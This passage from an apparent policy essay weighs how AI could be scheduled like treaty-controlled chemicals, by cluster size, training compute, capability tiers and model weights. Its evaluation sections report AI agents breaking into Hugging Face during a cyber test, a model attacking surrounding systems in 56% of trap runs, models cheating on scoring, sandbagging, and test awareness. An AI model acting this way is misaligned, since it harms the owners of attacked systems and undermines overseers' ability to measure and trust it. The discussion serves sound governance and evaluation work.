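| Medium | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | Also report the main uses each year and accept random inspections |
| Large | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 | Also accept continuous monitoring of how the chips are used |
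| Very large | Over 100,000 | Also get approval before building or expanding |

The boundary at 10,000 roughly matches the size that satellites can find, so inspectors could check from outside whether governments had declared their large clusters. The number of sites would also be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, many of which contain no AI chips. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 MW, the power needed for about 100 H100s. Routinely inspecting all of them would take a much larger agency than the OPCW, but registering the ones with AI chips might be feasible.

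Each additional threshold gives owners an incentive to build just below it. A cloud company could build sites of 9,900 H100-equivalents to avoid a 10,000 threshold, much as NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall below US export-control limits. A treaty could reduce this incentive by making duties rise gradually within each class, for example by linking the chance of an inspection to capacity.

Speed is a more serious problem. A medium cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so annual reports and occasional inspections would very likely come too late. A small cluster, which only has to register, is not much safer if it has several hundred chips. If negotiators adopt MIRI's limit on training runs, they need something close to MIRI's single low limit on clusters, with its high costs and doubtful enforcement.

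Size classes become much more practical if the limit on training runs is 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach that limit, and one of 10,000 would need about 117 days, which leaves inspectors some time to act. Negotiators therefore have to decide how large a training run they are willing to leave unmonitored before they set cluster classes, and then revise both limits together as training becomes more efficient.

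## Sorting training runs by compute

A limit on training runs restricts the total computation used to train one model, regardless of the cluster's size or how long the run takes, while a cluster limit restricts how fast someone can compute. Training computation is measured in FLOP, as chemical thresholds are measured in tonnes. A treaty could attach one duty to a run of 10^22 FLOP and a stricter one to a run of 10^24, much as a phosgene plant's duties grow with its output.

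The comparison is loose because tonnes of phosgene measure a plant's output, while FLOP measure an input to training, and two runs of 10^24 FLOP can produce models of very different ability. Schedule 2 counts consumption as well as production, so there is some precedent for counting an input. The chemical thresholds also cover a year's activity, whereas the AI thresholds written so far cover a run or a model, so a developer can't get under them by training more slowly. How to add up the compute of a run that someone has split into pieces is a separate problem.

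### Three bands in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs into three bands by compute. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without telling anybody. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP.

*Article IV* of the treaty version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the duties for the middle band. A government must send the treaty's agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP before a run starts, and let agency staff examine the training data under supervision. The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run. If the agency has not replied after 30 days, the run can go ahead, but the agency can extend this deadline repeatedly, subject to appeal. During the run, the agency can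 demand checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behavior.

These duties are much heavier than those on a phosgene plant, whose owner does not need the OPCW's permission to produce. The middle band is closer to Schedule 1, although the activity it covers may be ordinary.

The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training also covers further training of older models, which matters because many existing models already exceed the main limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using both, but no one could legally train DeepSeek-R1 further in a single run with more than about 2.5% of its original training compute.

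Under the draft, officials would count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the plain number of operations performed, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers would therefore count in full, although TPP would give those operations only half the weight of 16-bit ones. If "equivalent" means in proportion to bit length, 10^24 operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 2 × 10^24. Given Wassenaar's experience with short numbers, it seems wise not to discount them.

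Compute alone does not show whether a large model is medical or general. *Article IV* addresses this by letting the treaty's executive council vote, by a two-thirds majority, to exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempted run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

### Higher lines in law

Legislators have chosen much higher thresholds and attached much lighter duties to them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not ban such models, but the company must notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that contests the presumption must show that its model does not pose such risks despite the compute used to train it.

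California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have used the same compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

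*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty with no fixed compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Developers above the threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to ensure that work on the model paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models. Unlike some rival plans, it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

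They probably left the number out because, as they found, other treaty proposals start regulating at anything from 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals set more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge's, for instance, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. Delegating the number would let governments sign sooner, but they would still have to agree on it before the treaty could restrict any training.

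| Line (FLOP) | Where | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Report in advance, get approval, accept monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, post-training only | Ban |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| 10^26 | California | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |
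| Left to safety institutes | Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |

The MIRI draft would forbid a hypothetical training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times its limit. A company that wanted to sell the resulting model in Europe would have to notify the European Commission and test it. California's frontier law would impose no duties on the company.

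Diplomacy between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, has not reached the question of compute thresholds. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals made in September 2026 by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over major cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving military AI. The reported proposals include no limit on training. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), a pair of American and Chinese perspectives, also concerns acceptable uses of AI in national security. A state could obey rules like these while training models of any size.

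Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their summit that month without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. A training limit agreed between Washington and Beijing still looks a long way off.

### Why drafters choose compute

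*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, makes the legal case for using compute as a threshold. Developers can't train a model without compute, they can estimate it before they start, and others can check it afterwards. Because it is a number, a court does not have to decide what "advanced" means. A large run costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out students, academics and small companies.

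The most useful of these properties is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a model that is at least partly trained, and by then someone may be able to steal a copy.

Compute is also hard to fake, within limits. An inspector who knows that a site holds 5,000 H100s can calculate that they can perform at most about 1.3 × 10^25 16-bit operations in 30 days. But the owner can claim that most of the work was inference, and the inspector can't tell from this calculation whether that is true.

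The alternatives to compute look worse as triggers. Scholefield and colleagues review several that other researchers have considered. Training data quality has no standard measure, and the number of weights in a model rises with training compute but is harder to monitor. PauseAI would also regulate models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but admits that this rule may be hard to enforce because capabilities are difficult to predict.

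Sorting training runs by compute is useful only if compute is related to ability. Researchers have found that as developers add compute, data and weights together, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly, a pattern known as scaling laws. Practical skills improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

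Some researchers think sudden jumps in capability come from how people score the tests. If only an exactly right answer earns a point, steady improvement doesn't show in the scores until it is nearly complete. This is a fair criticism of the word "emergence", but it doesn't help a regulator much, since a nearly correct answer is often useless in practice and a correct one may be dangerous. The jumps are a reason to set a compute threshold a margin below the scale that worries people.

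### Why compute and capability diverge

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves about threefold a year. The law article cites research suggesting that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, and the highest published estimates reach about 60-fold. The estimates differ so much partly because the lower ones mostly track improvements in algorithms, while the highest probably also include what latecomers gain by learning from existing models.

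Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Another advance of that size would make any threshold about seven times too high, with little warning.

A second problem is that models can improve after training without any change to their weights. A reasoning model does better on hard problems when it has more time, for example to write out many intermediate steps or to make several attempts and choose the best. This is called inference-time scaling, and it is not included in any of the thresholds above. Scher and colleagues describe OpenAI's o-series, its first line of reasoning models, as an early sign that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs. They also say that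 if a model could do catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

Adding inference compute to the total would not fix this, because the threshold would then rank models by how much people use them. According to the law article, a widely used system can use several orders of magnitude more compute answering users than it did in training.

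Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar gap. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, 5 × 10^22 to have it write out worked answers, and 3 × 10^23 to train a small model to imitate them. The small model may inherit much of the large one's skill, but its total is only 3 × 10^23 if nothing but its own training counts. The EU's rule also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which raises the total only to 3.5 × 10^23. Counting the large model's training as well would better reflect the small model's skill, but then every small model trained on the answers of such a large model would have a total above 10^26.

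There is no agreed standard for what training compute includes, as the law article points out, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. This limitation matters more now that pre-training is no longer nearly all of the work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, the less capable model released earlier that year. OpenAI appears to have put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

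OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary. Still, the reversal complicates sorting models by FLOP, because a threshold between the two models' totals would have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one, though both came from the same company in the same year.

### How far a fixed limit drifts

If training becomes three times as efficient each year and the MIRI limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, a legal run after one year could produce a model that would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP today. After two years, a legal run could produce a model that would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, roughly twice what DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took. The limit would then allow new models at least as capable as some it prohibited when governments signed.

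To hold ability level, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the limit after t years should be:

10^24 ÷ g^t

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The tenfold row is a round number between the published estimates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 run after two years | Level limit after one year | Level limit after two years |
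|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

At the threefold rate, the limit would have to halve about every seven and a half months, and the banned band would cover the whole monitored band in a little over four years. That schedule is demanding but conceivable. At the sixtyfold rate, the limit would have to halve every two months. After two years it would be 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which no treaty could police, because on Scher and colleagues' assumptions a single H100 could perform that much computation in a little over three days.

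The sixtyfold row probably overstates the danger. An efficiency estimate measures how little compute developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached, so it doesn't establish that a run of 10^24 FLOP could reach a new one. If the highest estimates include learning from larger models, a ban on training larger models would also slow efficiency gains.

The MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient training to slow this drift, and it allows monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary, because a limit on compute alone would not stop algorithms from improving. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are neither monitored nor limited to the approved list. If training efficiency triples each year, a 10^22 FLOP run two years from now would be worth 9 × 10^22 FLOP today, so the monitoring threshold needs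 revising just as much as the threshold for the ban.

How often governments revise the threshold therefore matters. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to review their threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as "every couple of months". With threefold annual gains, a yearly review would leave the limit up to three times too high just before each meeting. The MIRI draft's emergency power to change cluster limits for thirty days also covers FLOP thresholds, but either the United States or China could stop a change from lasting beyond that.

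Negotiators could reverse that default by having the limit fall by two-thirds every year unless the council votes to stop it, so that it would keep falling during a deadlock. No published draft seems to include such a clause. The rate would be a guess made at signing, and if efficiency grew more slowly than expected, the treaty would ban harmless work.

### A filter or a verdict

Defenders of compute thresholds know most of this. They mainly reply that a threshold should only start an inquiry. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and Scholefield and colleagues call it an "initial filter". On this view, it hardly matters that compute is a poor measure of danger, as long as the models above the line include most of the ones worth testing. Tests of what a model can do then determine how to treat it.

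The EU rule fits this reply well. If the Commission's presumption about a model is wrong, the company can contest it, and the mistake leads to some paperwork and testing. The chemical schedules also work as a filter. But the reply addresses only models that are flagged unnecessarily, which testers can examine. They never see a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that the largest runs usually reach a new ability first, which gives governments and companies time to study it and prepare defenses before models trained with less compute catch up. This is plausible, and it implies that a threshold meant to single out the newest models for close scrutiny should rise over time. Developers increased the compute behind leading models by four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover more models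 that no longer need special attention. A threshold meant to keep a given ability out of reach would have to fall, because later models can reach that ability with less compute.

Thresholds set for these two purposes diverge quickly. If both start at 10^25 FLOP, and one rises fourfold a year while the other falls by two-thirds a year, then after two years the first is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the second is about 1.1 × 10^24, a 144-fold difference. This difference in purpose explains much of the disagreement between legislators, who have chosen high thresholds, and treaty drafters, who mostly prefer low ones.

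The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so that number can't be defended as a filter for choosing which models to test, because the banned models would never be trained. Its exemptions cover only activities that officials already consider safe. Scher and colleagues argue instead that the limit should be conservative, because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities and a limit set too high could be disastrous. That follows if a single mistake could end in human extinction, as they believe. A government that thinks the likely harm is smaller, or that defenses could contain it, has little reason to ban runs of a size that companies already carry out, and would do better to use 10^24 FLOP as a threshold for testing.

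## Sorting models by what they can do

If a compute threshold only selects models for testing, governments still have to decide what to do with the results. AI companies already use test results to sort their models into capability tiers, which are based on what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. A model distilled from a larger one would be in the same tier if it performed as well.

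### The levels that companies use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

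Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for chemical and biological weapons that people already know how to make (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels, which mark the point where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

| Level | What the model can do | What the company plans or promises |
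|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give people with basic training real help in making a known threat | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
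| OpenAI High, cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | As for High above, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehavior in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
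| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic CB-2 (April 2026 wording) | Significantly help others, such as moderately funded expert teams, do damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat |

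Like the chemical schedules, these tiers rank models by danger and impose stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. Phosgene is in Schedule 3 partly because of its commercial uses, but commercial value does not lower a model's rating under OpenAI's levels.

A treaty could usefully copy OpenAI's baseline. The company judges how much a model helps with weapons by comparing it with the tools people had in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous year's models instead, every new one might look like a small step, and none would cross the threshold.

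The companies' lists don't match. Anthropic's April policy has four thresholds: the two for weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, so a model could be rated Critical at OpenAI for its hacking ability while an equally skilled model at Anthropic would have no cyber rating under that policy.

### From a scenario to a rating

OpenAI's cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is the best-documented example of how a company applies a threshold. The rating process starts with a scenario in which an attacker, or the model acting on its own, breaks into military or industrial systems using working attacks (exploits) on flaws the systems' makers don't know about (zero-days). OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediately harmful or impossible to remedy.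 It removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not meet these criteria.

OpenAI describes the ability that would make the scenario possible, and this description is the Critical wording in the table. Staff then run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available tools, because a serious attacker would try to get the same.

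Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned about contamination, which usually means that the test's answers were in the model's training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

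Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. Astra took control of the computer running the browser, and on the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

The evidence goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

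The rating depended on judgment as well as scores. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes two. The company may have tested more, and its conclusion looks reasonable, but an outsider could not tell from the threshold's wording how many would be enough.

OpenAI also had room to interpret what the rating required. In 2025 it promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (OpenAI). It paused some training for two weeks and held back its larger runs for longer, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting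 the framework. The new version does not seem to have come out before the rating, since press accounts in late October still used the 2025 wording for the level.

OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by the time it announced the rating on 1 September, and no outside body had the authority to reject that argument. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had argued that the framework mostly leaves out how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

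### Where models stood in late 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical cyber level, and the company initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. On 27 October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, also a Critical model, to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra costs half as much as the model it replaces and that OpenAI gives entering invoices into accounting software as an example of a typical job for it. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for approved security teams, at the same level on 5 November.

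Within eight weeks, OpenAI's top tier included a cheap office product. A treaty that imposed Schedule 1 duties on Critical models, with a ceiling on holdings and almost no trade, would have had to outlaw a bookkeeping tool. OpenAI instead kept Astra's protections on Terra and sold it widely.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold in May, so this classification means something different than it would have in April. Under the April wording, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately funded, expert-backed team. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the newer test as whether the model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that gave an expert team substantial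 help without replacing the best specialists would probably have met the April threshold but not the new one.

The placement may also have changed since. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its stock-market listing, but does not identify which part.

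Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy since September 2023, four of them from 2026. AI tiers probably need frequent revision, because models' abilities and the tests for them both change quickly. But a company can move its own threshold just as one of its models approaches it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company had a good reason.

### What a treaty would have to add

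A treaty schedule would need tests that two rival governments could run and get the same result. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its policy therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and that others judge it. That may be sensible for a company, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would want to know in advance what counts as a breach.

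Publishing the tests would help governments agree on them, but it would also let developers train on the answers. A treaty body could publish the type of task and the scoring rules, keep the actual tasks secret, and replace them regularly, much as OpenAI replaced ExploitBench with newer flaws. Tests of weapons knowledge are also a security risk, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen would itself be worth stealing.

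The schedule would also need an outside judge. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must submit safety arguments and which arguments are good enough. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available. Sofi wants to require developers to submit the results of their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an expert body. He notes that companies publish tests of whether their models could help start a pandemic but typically don't publish tests of whether they could help with a chemical attack.

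Voluntary review has begun on a small scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Such a reviewer can embarrass a company but cannot change a rating.

Competition makes it harder for a company to judge itself. OpenAI reserves the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development when its safety measures fell short. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A treaty that bound every developer would remove this excuse, at least among its members.

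Ruling on a model before it exists is much harder. The family entries in Schedule 1 cover relatives of sarin that no chemist has made, because a chemist can tell from a structure whether it belongs to the family, but nobody can run a hacking test on an untrained model. Anthropic once tried to leave a margin by testing whether a model would still be below the threshold after a sixfold scale-up, but in October 2024 it conceded that its methods could not predict this with confidence.

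Abilities can also rise quickly between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI models' scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for a newer model in November.

A treaty could split the decision about a model's schedule into stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches customers. Treaty inspectors could test unfinished copies of a model during training and pause the run if a score got too close to a threshold. The decision to let training start would still have to rest on other evidence, such as planned compute or the abilities of the developer's previous model.

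### How much a score depends on the tester

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of earlier steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day. The first score allows a fair comparison between companies, and the second is closer to what a customer with good tools could get.

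METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes about half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. A schedule that listed every model with a horizon above 40 hours would include GPT-5.6 Sol under two of these scoring rules but not the third.

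An AI schedule could follow the missile regime, which rates a rocket by its greatest possible range, and count the best score that any reasonable test software produces. For Astra that would be 99.9%. This works less well when a model cheats, because exploiting a hole in the scoring shows that the model can find such holes, not that it can do 270 hours of skilled work. The schedule would need rules on cheating, the number of attempts and the tools allowed.

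Low scores deserve particular suspicion. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will later get out of a model, because users keep finding better tools and instructions. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A government could deliberately leave out the same techniques to keep a model off a schedule.

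Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI has the same worry and tries to make its tests resemble real use.

One of OpenAI's results is hard to interpret for this reason. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI then created a trap in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI may well have trained Astra to behave better, but a model that recognized the trap would have had the same result.

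That test measured behavior. Tests of ability have a corresponding problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real level during an evaluation. OpenAI's framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's real score. Laboratories don't need to make such a correction when they measure a chemical's toxicity.

### The model or the product

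Anthropic released one model as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A chemical schedule would cover one substance sold under two names with a single entry. Drafters of an AI schedule would have to choose whether to list the underlying model, which would put both products in the same tier, or to list each product by what its users can get it to do.

Safeguards can greatly change test results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) describes a test on known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. Astra, with its protective filters on, refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. On another hacking test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, presumably with Astra's filters off. The two models seem close in ability but differ greatly as products. OpenAI designed and ran these tests.

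A product's tier would therefore also depend on a measurement of how well its safeguards hold. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick models into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI has further filters behind them. How many successful attempts a treaty should tolerate is a political question, and would depend on how much harm one success could do.

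Some safeguards also fail if a model's weights are stolen. The thief can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers, and may be able to remove trained refusals by further training. Weak chemical mixtures are exempt only if they are hard to separate. By the same reasoning, safeguards should lower a model's tier only for people who cannot bypass them.

This suggests giving the same system two entries. One would cover the model without safeguards and set duties for whoever holds the weights. The other would cover each product and set rules on who may use it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would then share a model entry but could have different product entries. Astra and Terra could both be in the top tier for security while millions of people used them for invoices. OpenAI already reassesses a model when it significantly changes how people can use it, such as by letting customers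 train it further or releasing its weights, and a treaty would need the same rule.

### Listing by ability, by index or by precaution

A schedule based on measured abilities, like the company tiers, stays closest to the harm that governments want to prevent, and a developer can understand why its model is on the list. But the tests come late and need constant replacement, and the developer has a reason to score low.

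A general index avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for instance, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, so tampering with one test would have little effect on it. Officials could compare models from different countries on one scale and use the trend to estimate when the next generation would cross a threshold.

An index averages over the abilities that matter, so a specialist model could score poorly overall and still be very good at designing toxins. OpenAI recommends Astra over Terra for the hardest coding tasks but places both at the Critical cyber level, so an index threshold between the two would separate models that belong in the same cyber tier. Listing by index would also cover models whose general skill poses no particular danger. An index makes more sense as a signal for closer testing.

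Listing by precaution reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI did something similar in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach the High cyber level, and again when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but it called the assessments this required "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on them, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

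That commitment resembles a family entry in the chemical schedules. It names a reference case and covers everything beyond it, without requiring proof that a particular new model is dangerous.

Developers can also take precautions before training a model. The HuffPost Greece article *Anthropic* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, to January 2027, in the first training stage of its next model. He wanted better protection for the weights and stricter alignment standards first, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Unlike a company, which can delay training on its own judgment, a treaty body would need to cite a rule.

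For example, a rule could combine the three methods. Any model that scored above a named reference model on a general index would automatically go into the upper tier. The developer could get it moved down if an outside laboratory showed that its dangerous abilities fell below the threshold. The rule would work tolerably if the upper tier required testing and strong security, since the developer of a harmless model would lose only some time and money. It would be a poor basis for a ban, because it would block many harmless models.

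### Whether governments could agree on a line

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that governments can negotiate such limits at present. He argues that they first need a shared sense of danger, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis created, and then agreement that the danger calls for action. In his view, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States, and every extra participant would make a deal less likely. He also warns that China might join talks to slow American progress. He writes that in past talks on conventional arms, China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

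That warning applies to capability tiers. Whoever chooses the reference model or the test decides which countries' products a schedule covers first. If the leading models are American, Beijing could propose a threshold just below them, Washington could reply with one just above, and both proposals would look technical. The September summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement, also fits his account.

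His argument is less persuasive where it relies on the nature of biological weapons. He points out that they are easy to make but hard to use, since they can infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He would rather ask how to supplement existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Cyberattacks don't carry the same risk, and a state that launches one can still be vulnerable to the next, so governments may have more reason to fear the same models.

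A shared sense of danger could also come partly from testing. American and Chinese officials could run the same cyber tests on their own countries' models and exchange the results without agreeing to any limit. Each would have good reason to distrust the other's low scores but would find high scores easier to believe.

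## Model weights and training methods as listed items

Chemical inspectors can find a diversion by comparing what a plant bought with what it sold. This check doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. The copy is also easy to move. A 1,280 GB file, enough for a model with 640 billion weights, fits on a portable drive and would take about 17 minutes to send over a 10 Gbit/s link.

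A training method is even harder to track than model weights. It may be a few pages of mathematics, or something an engineer remembers after changing jobs, so inspectors can't weigh it or seal it in a storeroom. Yet a better method can help a secret project as much as thousands of extra chips.

A ceiling like the 1 tonne allowed for Schedule 1 chemicals would mean little for model weights or training methods. For weights, a treaty could regulate who holds them, how securely, and who may receive them. For methods, it could regulate who uses them and perhaps who works on them, which would intrude much further into people's lives.

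### An export entry for weights

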